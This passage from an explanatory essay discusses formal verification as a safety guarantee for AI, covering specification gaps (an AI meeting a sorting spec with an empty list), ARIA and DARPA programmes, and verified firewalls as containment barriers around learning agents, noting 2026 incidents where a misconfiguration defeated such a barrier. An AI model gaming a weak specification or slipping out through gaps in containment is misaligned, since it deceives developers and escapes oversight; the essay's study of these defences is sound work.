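Making proofs easier to produce makes a bad specification more dangerous in one respect, because it also becomes easier to produce a convincing certificate for the wrong property. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is trivial. The developer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be harder to fool than ordinary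 tests, because a proof must cover every case. That is true for a fixed specification, but a checker cannot verify that the specification matches what its author meant.

The 2026 results therefore answer one doubt about formal guarantees but leave the others largely unchanged. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems, and saw modelling and specification as the main difficulty. Ammann agrees that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA now funds tools that help people find gaps in these specifications and assumptions, for example by showing unusual cases where a proposed rule gives the wrong answer.

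AI may eventually help with these parts too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. Someone still has to decide which answer is right, and that decision is partly political when it concerns acceptable risk.

### What success looks like in a narrow domain

For a narrow guarantee to count as a success, independent experts should accept that the specification captures the harm in question. The world model should match the system as people use it, and a trusted program should check the proof. Attackers should then try to break the real system, because an attack can expose a false assumption that no proof would reveal. ARIA's 2026 funding call has one track for teams that build verified components and another for teams that attack them.

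A programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA met most of these conditions about a decade ago. According to Ammann, its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of which was a helicopter that could carry a crew. The programme demonstrated secure software but did not prove that the helicopter would never crash.

Code translation is a more recent success and the first example Dalrymple and colleagues give of a problem their framework could solve. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system that translates definitions and theorems from Rocq, one proof language, into Lean, another. AI models produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook. The original code determines what a correct translation must satisfy, so a program can generate the specification automatically, but almost no other task comes with such a complete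 description of the right answer.

None of these demonstrations covers the behaviour of a learning agent. The nearest practical goal is probably to verify the barriers around such an agent. Dalrymple's favoured test case in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, the software that controls which connections a network accepts. A rule such as "no data leaves this test network" can be written without defining harm or modelling the agent's reasoning, and it would apply even if the agent believed the outside world was simulated.

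Such a barrier would have been useful in the Anthropic incidents of 2026, but a proof about the firewall's code alone would not have caught the misconfiguration behind them. The world model would have to include the settings and every other route out of the network, and someone would have to check that it matched the actual network. This is demanding, but far more manageable than modelling everyone an agent might affect, because engineers can inspect cables and settings. The barrier would also protect people only while the agent stayed behind it. An agent that sends emails, buys goods or repairs other people's software has to act outside it, where its developers still need a usable definition of harm.
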